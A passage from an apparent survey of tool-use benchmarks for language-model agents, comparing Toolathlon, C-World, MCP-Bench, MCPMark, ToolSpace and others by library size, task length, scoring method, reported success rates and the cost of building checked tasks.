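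Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate at release, completing 26 of the 47 tasks (55.3%). Its average completion was 85.8%, so it nearly completed many of the tasks it failed. GPT-5.1 succeeded on only 19.1% and made fewer than three working calls per task, often because it stopped after an error. Three people with experience of language-model agents used the same tools and instructions and succeeded 93.6% of the time, with about ten working calls per task. Their results are good evidence that the tasks are solvable and the checks aren't far too strict.

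### C-World: 5,571 tools and no recorded answers

C-World has a far larger library than Toolathlon or ComplexMCP. Xi and colleagues collected 5,571 working tools from 276 MCP servers, covering 204 applications such as Gmail and GitHub. An agent starts with only a search function, which it must use to find the other tools. A language model wrote the 50 tasks around groups of related tools, then reworded them to remove any tool names.

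The tasks are long, with models averaging between 11 and 52 calls. More calls didn't mean better results; GPT-4o mini made the most and ranked last. A program between the agent and the tools can also cause time-outs, corrupt a response or change the user's requirements halfway through a task.

C-World has no recorded target, and its runs aren't repeatable because its main version depends on live services. A program checks the format and order of the calls and counts how many sources the agent used. Three language models then vote on questions such as whether the agent completed the task and whether the responses support its answer. On 40 requests, two of these judges agreed with people's rankings of models almost as closely as people agreed with one another. This supports using their votes to compare models, but it doesn't show that the verdict on any one run is right.

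### MCP-Bench and MCPMark

MCP-Bench and MCPMark both use MCP servers but differ mainly in who writes and scores the tasks. In MCP-Bench, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 104 tasks for 250 tools on 28 live servers. One task is to find recent papers, clinical trials and safety reports on a mutation found in melanoma. Ten irrelevant servers add more than 100 tools to each task. A program checks whether the calls are valid, and a language model judges the result.

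In *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), experts and AI agents together wrote 127 tasks, each with its own checking script. Each task uses one of only five servers, which include GitHub and Notion. Agents averaged 17.4 tool calls per task. At release, GPT-5 succeeded on 52.6% of attempts and solved 33.9% of the tasks on all four attempts. The instructions average 289 words and often list the steps, so MCPMark tests planning less than Toolathlon does.

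### Figures instead of ticks

The next table compares these benchmarks with PlanBench-XL, MCP-Atlas and the banking domain of τ³-bench.

| Benchmark | Tools in the library | Visible tools | Length of a task | Source of responses | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLATE | 1,000 | a searched list, up to 100 in one version | 4–7 calls requested for most tasks | lookup table | exact match with a recorded result |
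| PlanBench-XL | 1,665, of which 1,110 in the standard test | up to 30 more with each search | 5–9 calls in the shortest solution, 26 turns on average | synthetic tools | recorded answer, obtained from a working tool |
| C-World | 5,571 | those the agent finds | 11–52 calls, depending on the model | live services or a language model | log checks and three LLM judges |
| Toolathlon | 604 | 28–128 | about 20 turns | real software, partly online | one script per task |
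| ComplexMCP | 315 | 315 | about 10 calls, over 60 at most | sandbox with a seed | final-state check |
| MCP-Bench | 250 | over 100 | at most 20 rounds, each with one or more calls | live services | rule checks and an LLM judge |
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | 6–37 | 9.8 calls | live services | LLM judge with a list of facts |
| MCPMark | 157 | 9–94 | 17.4 calls | real software, partly online | one script per task |
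| τ³-bench banking | 65 | 14 at the start | 9.5 calls | sandbox | final-state check |

ComplexMCP has less than a third as many tools as SLATE, but its agents see at least three times as many at once as SLATE's do. Toolathlon's agents also see dozens of tools at once. As tests of how a model copes with a long list of tools, these two benchmarks are at least as demanding as SLATE. SLATE and PlanBench-XL are better suited to testing agents that get their tools from a search.

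None of the table's benchmarks with more than 1,000 tools both runs real software and compares the final state with a recorded target. This missing combination describes the gap more usefully than the number of ticks does.

### Scores from late 2026

*ToolSpace* (Dong and colleagues, November 2026) reports more recent scores for AutomationBench, a 2026 workflow-automation benchmark by Shepard and Salimans. It also includes the banking domain of τ³-bench. Dong and colleagues created a harder "Pro" version of each benchmark by adding related tools and joining them into longer tasks. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the seven models tested.

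| Model | AutomationBench | AutomationBench Pro | Banking | Banking Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 60.5 | 22.3 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 24.7 | 46.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 49.7 | 24.0 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 37.1 | 12.2 |

Both Pro versions have long tasks and scripts that check the results. Models averaged 56 to 61 calls per task on AutomationBench Pro, compared with 27 to 44 on the original. But it isn't clear that either version has a large tool library. ToolSpace draws on 2,042 tools in total, while each Pro version adds only tools that share data or records with the original tools.

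Length probably explains much of the drop in scores. If every step carried the same risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so Claude Opus 5.5's score on AutomationBench would fall from 59% to 35%. It fell further, to 26%. The Pro tasks may be harder in other ways, since they involve more applications, but some may also be faulty. Three experts reviewed all the candidate tasks and their scripts in two days, and 398 tasks passed. At eight hours a day, they had less than two and a half minutes per task.

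### Why the combination is expensive

Building a Toolathlon task took a graduate student four to six hours, and each round of checking took about five more hours per task. Building all 108 tasks and checking them once therefore comes to more than 1,000 hours. At that rate, one person would need about five years to build and check 1,000 tasks. Each MCPMark task took three to five hours of expert time, even with help from AI agents.

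A larger library also makes each check harder to write, because every extra tool is another possible route to the goal and another way to damage something. ComplexMCP avoids this problem by allowing only tasks with a single correct outcome, which experts have to confirm by hand. Li and colleagues say this manual work is why the benchmark has only 47 tasks.

Long tasks also require tools whose outputs other tools can use. Public MCP servers often need repairs before they can support this. The Toolathlon team found bugs and missing functions in many of them, and wrote some servers themselves.

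Designers who use live services don't have to build the software themselves, but the outcomes are harder to check. *DynamicMCPBench* scores the effects of an agent's calls on live servers and uses a language model to judge whether two effects are equivalent. The judge allows the benchmark to accept more of the correct solutions, but it also brings back the errors of LLM judging.

Running the tests also costs money. ComplexMCP's tool descriptions take up about 30,000 tokens, and the model receives them about 12 times per task, for a total of about 360,000 tokens. At the same length per tool, C-World's descriptions would take up about 530,000 tokens each time, so a library that large practically requires a search program.

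### What synthetic data solves and sacrifices

Synthetic benchmarks avoid most of this work. Nobody has to register accounts, repair servers or reset an inbox, and the tools can return the same response every time. The designer can also start from a working series of calls and have a language model write a request that those calls would satisfy, so the designer knows at least one solution in advance.

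ToolSpace takes this approach but draws partly on real tools. Dong and colleagues searched recorded agent runs for pairs of calls in which the second used a value from the first, dealt with the same record or recovered from an error. A program then chains these pairs together and executes each step, going back if one fails. Of the 804 environments, only the 181 with tools that change anything need an artificial database. Most of the others reuse recorded responses. This process produced 34,376 runs for training agents.

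Every ToolSpace task has passed a replay, in which the original calls run again from the starting state and satisfy all the checks. This proves that each task has a solution, but not that the checks would reject a near-miss or accept a different correct solution. Failures to do so were the two main weaknesses of final-state checks in τ-bench and its successors.

A large synthetic library may also be less demanding than its size suggests. For *ToolVerse*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) generated about 4,400 tools for training agents, but divided them among 422 environments with 5 to 20 tools each. The agent is rewarded only if it makes every recorded call with matching arguments, so it gets no reward for succeeding with an equivalent tool.

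SLATE has different limitations. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that its simulator leaves out delays, temporary failures and unstable services. Its plans are also fixed, so the agent does not have to plan, and the benchmark may favour Claude models because Claude wrote it.

C-World tests how much simulation changes a ranking, because Xi and colleagues ran nine models on the same 50 tasks with both live and simulated tools. They report a rank correlation of 0.883 and conclude that simulated tools can reliably replace live ones. But that figure matches the correlation with live scores from only the first stage of each task, before a planning component started to correct the models. With live scores for the whole task, the published results give a correlation of only 0.60. GPT-5.2, for instance, ranked third with simulated tools and seventh with live ones.
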